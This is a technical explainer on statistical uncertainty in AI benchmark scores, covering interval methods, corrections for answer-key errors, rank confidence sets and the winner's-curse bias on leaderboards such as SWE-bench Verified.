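The most common interval, the normal approximation, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The main alternatives are the Wilson interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval starts with every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *x* right answers and *y* wrong ones, the accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *y*, and the interval cuts off 2.5% of that distribution at each end.

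| 95% interval | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right | 880 of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4–104.6% | 100–100% | 86.0–90.0% |
| Wilson | 76.4–99.1% | 83.9–100% | 85.8–89.9% |
| Bayesian | 76.2–98.8% | 83.9–99.9% | 85.8–89.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1–99.9% | 83.2–100% | 85.8–90.0% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters with 1,000 items, but with 20, the normal approximation produces an interval that extends above 100% for a nearly perfect model and has zero width for a perfect one.

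Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed items, also contained it too rarely, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%. The Bayesian interval had an advantage because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution used as that interval's prior. The Wilson interval did well without this advantage, so it is a safe default.

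In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small benchmarks whose items come in groups, the usual correction for groups still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the right coverage, but the researchers had generated the data from that same model.

### Three ways to include the key

Suppose a model matches the key on 880 of 1,000 items. Experts audit 200 random items and find 12 wrong keys, so the estimated key error rate *e* is 6%, with an interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. On those 12 items, the model was right 8 times, gave the key's wrong answer 3 times and another wrong answer once. An analyst wants an interval for the model's true accuracy on all questions of this kind.

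The most cautious method is to widen the usual interval by the largest possible bias. If the model is right on a share *t* of the items with a wrong key,

true accuracy − measured accuracy = *e*(*t* − *r*),

which must lie between −*e* and +*e*. The analyst doesn't know *e* exactly, so the bias limit is the top of its interval, 10.2 points. There is a 2.5% chance that *e* is higher than that. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the analyst uses a 97.5% interval for the score, 85.5% to 90.1%. Adding 10.2 points on each side gives 75.3% to 100%. This requires no assumption about the model, but it also ignores what the audit showed about the model's answers.

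Another method is to simulate the unknown quantities:

1. Draw a measured accuracy *m* from a beta distribution with parameters 881 and 121.
2. Draw *e* from one with parameters 13 and 189, for 12 wrong keys and 188 right ones.
3. Draw *r* from one with parameters 4 and 10, for 3 repeated mistakes and 9 other answers.
4. Calculate *a* = (*m* − *er*) / (1 − *e*).
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

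The interval is about 89% to 96%, centred near 92%. Because *a* is the accuracy on sound items, this assumes the model is equally accurate on items with a wrong key. That looks doubtful here, since the model got only 8 of those 12 right. The method is most useful when nobody has recorded the right answers, or when *e* comes from one audit and *r* from another.

With a random audit and stored answers, the analyst can instead put an interval around the audit-corrected score. The correction is +1 on 8 audited items, −1 on 3 and 0 on the other 189. The average correction is 2.5 points, which raises the score to 90.5%. The corrected score has a standard error of 1.7 points, which combines 1.5 from the audit and 0.9 from the choice of items.

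| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | What it assumes about the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Wilson interval | 88.0% | 85.8–89.9% | No errors |
| Largest possible bias | None | 75.3–100% | The audit gives a valid upper limit for *e* |
| Simulated *e* and *r* | 92% | 89–96% | The model is as accurate on wrongly keyed items as on others |
| Audit-corrected score | 90.5% | 87.1–93.9% | The audit is random and its answers are right |

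The audit-corrected score is the best choice here. It lies outside the usual interval, so the usual interval was too narrow as well as centred too low. If the same pattern of errors continued, auditing more items would reduce the corrected interval's margin from 3.4 points with 200 items to 2.2 with 600 and 1.8 with all 1,000.

### A range that more items cannot narrow

If the analyst knows that exactly 6% of the keys are wrong but not which ones, a measured accuracy of 88% means the true accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 94%. Adding more items with the same error rate would not narrow that range. Economists would say the true accuracy is partially identified.

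Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that when the data can only narrow a value to a range, a confidence interval can be designed to contain either the whole range or the one true value with 95% probability. Their example is an average for which some of the data are missing and the missing values could be anything.

To contain the whole range with 95% confidence, the analyst extends it by 1.96 standard errors at each end. With a standard error of 1.03 points, the interval is 80.0% to 96.0%. An interval that only has to contain the true value can be narrower, because the true value can't be near both ends of a wide range. If it is near the top, the interval can miss it only by ending too low, so the full 5% chance of error can be allowed at that end. The multiplier drops to 1.645, and the interval becomes 80.3% to 95.7%.

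The smaller multiplier fails when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then near both ends at once. Imbens and Manski therefore choose a multiplier *C* that satisfies

Φ(*C* + width of the range / standard error) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a number. If 0.5% of the keys are wrong, the range is 1 point wide and *C* is 1.68. As the range shrinks to nothing, *C* rises to the familiar 1.96.

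In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2007) found that Imbens and Manski's final result, for a range whose width has to be estimated, relies on a hidden assumption about how precise that estimate is. An audit sample gives only an estimate of *e*, so a leaderboard might as well use the interval for the whole range, which in this example is only 0.3 points wider at each end.

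Information about individual items narrows the range much more. Suppose reviewers identify the 60 wrong keys but can't work out the right answers, and the model matched 15 of the 60. Those 15 answers are wrong, and the other 45 could be right or wrong. The model also answered 865 sound items correctly, so its accuracy on this benchmark is between 86.5% and 91.0%.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

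Readers often check whether two models' intervals overlap, which can miss evidence that one model is better. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 88% on the same 1,000 items. Their Wilson intervals are 88.0% to 91.7% and 85.8% to 89.9%, which overlap by about half. But if only A is right on 40 items and only B is right on 20, the paired interval for the difference in their scores is 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is fairly good evidence that A is better.

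Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether two scores differ, even when the scores are independent. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, shows that when the intervals of two independent averages just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. It reaches 0.05 only when they overlap by about half the distance from an average to the end of its interval. The scores of models that answer the same items are not independent, and their intervals can overlap by more than this while the difference is still significant at the 0.05 level.

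Testing every pair separately creates the opposite problem. A leaderboard of 173 models has 14,878 pairs. If all the models were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still produce about 744 false differences.

### Confidence sets for ranks

In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) build confidence intervals for ranks from the differences between scores, adjusting for the number of comparisons. One of their examples ranks five areas of the United States by a measure of children's upward mobility.

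| Area | Estimate | Standard error | 95% set of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

An area's best possible rank is one plus the number of areas that are clearly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of areas minus the number that are clearly worse than it. Linton is clearly better than Trenton and Albany is clearly worse, so Trenton's rank is between 2 and 4. Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan could be second or last.

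A gap between two scores must exceed a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors to count as clear. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that finds this threshold by simulation. The program draws random errors with the same variances and correlations as the real scores, divides every gap between the errors by its standard error, and records the largest result. It repeats this many times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold. For independent scores of equal precision, the threshold is about 2.73 with five models and 3.16 with ten. The method also works for correlated scores, such as those of models that answer the same items.

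A buyer interested in one model needs a confidence set for that model's rank alone, which takes fewer comparisons and a lower threshold. Someone publishing a whole leaderboard needs sets that are all correct at once with 95% probability. The same approach can list every candidate that might rank in the top few. In the example, four of the five areas could be among the best two.

### The winner's curse

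The top model's score also tends to be too high, because a model in first place is more likely than others to have had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose two models would each solve 78% of all tasks of some kind, and both take a 500-task test. If their errors are independent, the higher of the two scores will be about 79% on average, so buyers who rely on the winner's score will, on average, expect about one percentage point too much.

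Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias and the uncertainty in the ranks with a method they call RULER. They applied it to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 coding systems on 500 tasks:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random with replacement, and keep every system's result on each task. The number is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.
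2. Rank the systems by their scores on the drawn tasks. Tied systems share the ranks they occupy.
3. For each position, take the system that landed there and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences for each position and multiply by √(268/500), because a smaller sample exaggerates luck. Subtract the result from the published score at that position.
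5. For each system, find how often it landed at each rank. The middle 80% of those ranks is its rank interval.
6. Go down the leaderboard and put systems in the same tier as long as all their rank intervals share at least one rank. When the next system's interval doesn't fit, start a new tier.

Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters because the published scores are already partly due to luck. With a full-size resample, a lucky lead would look too much like a real one.

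Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. RULER lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The two systems ranked first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system ranked first in 26.4%. Both leaders had a rank interval of 1 to 6, and the top tier contained 13 of the 173 systems. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

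Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues tested the score adjustment by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The improvement is smaller for a single leaderboard, because the adjustment removes average bias but not the luck in one result. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the typical error in the winner's score fell from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The adjustment can also overcorrect when the leader is far ahead.

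The rank intervals need more caution. Mogstad and colleagues show that ranks from an ordinary bootstrap can miss the true rank far too often when several candidates are nearly equal. RULER's smaller resamples reduce this problem, and Xu and colleagues prove that the tiers become correct as the number of tasks grows, provided that models within a tier are exactly equal and clear gaps separate the tiers. However, using 268 tasks per resample instead of 500 makes the random noise only 1.37 times as large. Xu and colleagues describe their intervals as summaries of the resamples and do not guarantee that all of them contain the true ranks. The 80% level used for the intervals is also lenient. At 95%, the top tier grows to 24 systems, and at 99% it grows to 29.

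The size of the top tier also depends on how the tasks are resampled. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues resampled all the tasks from each project together, the score adjustment barely changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. With so few projects, this is only a rough check.

### Resampling the key as well

RULER takes every recorded result as correct. If a faulty test rejects a good program, the program fails in all 5,000 resamples, and the rank intervals don't reflect the mistake. An analyst with a random audit can include errors of this kind by resampling the audited answers together with the items:

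1. Draw items with replacement, separately from the audited and unaudited parts of the benchmark.
2. For each model, average its marks under the old key over all the drawn items.
3. Add the model's average correction over the drawn audited items.
4. Rank the models by these corrected scores, and repeat.

The analyst must score all models on the same drawn items with the same corrections, so that shared errors cancel out of the gaps between scores. The repeated draws also provide the variances and correlations of the corrected scores. The analyst can give these to csranks to get rank sets that account for errors in the answer key without relying on bootstrap ranks.

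If the audit is too small for this, the analyst can use a latent class model's probabilities to draw a possible key for each item, then rescore all the AI models against those keys. Each round should begin by drawing a new value of *e*. The number of wrong keys among 1,000 varies by about 19 from one round to the next when *e* varies as much as a 200-item audit allows, but by only about 8 when *e* is fixed at 6%.

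Suppose ten models score 91.5%, 89.5%, 88.0%, 87.0%, 86.0%, 84.5%, 83.5%, 82.0%, 80.0% and 76.0% on the benchmark with 1,000 items. For simplicity, assume every gap has a standard error of 1.0 point from the choice of items. With the threshold of 3.16 standard errors, any gap above about 3.2 points is clear. The model at 88.0% has one model clearly above it and five clearly below it, so its rank is between 2 and 5.

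Now suppose the 200-item audit raises all ten scores by 2.5 points. The gaps stay the same, but the audit adds 1.1 points to the standard error of each gap, for a total of 1.5. A gap must now exceed 4.7 points to be clear. No model is clearly better than the third-ranked model and only three are clearly worse, so its rank is between 1 and 7.

Without an audit, a leaderboard can publish rank sets that hold over a range of assumptions. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), an economics paper, counts one society as better than another only if the interval for their difference stays above zero for every value of an unknown parameter in a chosen range. For a benchmark, the parameter could be the difference between two models' wrong-key agreement. If *e* is 6% and that difference is at most 25 points, key errors can shift a gap by up to 1.5 points. One model then counts as better on the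 sound items only if it leads by more than 3.2 + 1.5 = 4.7 points, and the ranks are again 1 to 7.

### A complete leaderboard entry

The entry for the model at 88.0% could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 88.0% (880 of 1,000 items, one run) |
| Key version | 1.2, with a public list of changes |
| Audited key error rate | 6.0% (12 of 200 random items), 95% interval 3.5–10.2% |
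| Answers on the 12 wrong keys | 8 right, 3 the same as the key, 1 other |
| 95% interval without key error | 85.8–89.9% |
| Audit-corrected score | 90.5% |
| 95% interval with key error | 87.1–93.9% |
| Rank | 3rd of 10 |
| 95% rank interval without key error | 2–5 |
| 95% rank interval with key error | 1–7 |
| Assumptions | Items are independent and typical of their kind; the audit sample is random; the auditors' answers are right; rank intervals hold for all ten models at once; no adjustment for the winner's curse |

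Benchmarks graded by a language model need additional reporting. Ayyagari proposes running each judge at least five times and publishing an interval for how often its verdicts change, the number of neighbouring models in the ranking that the data can't separate, and results from more than one judge.
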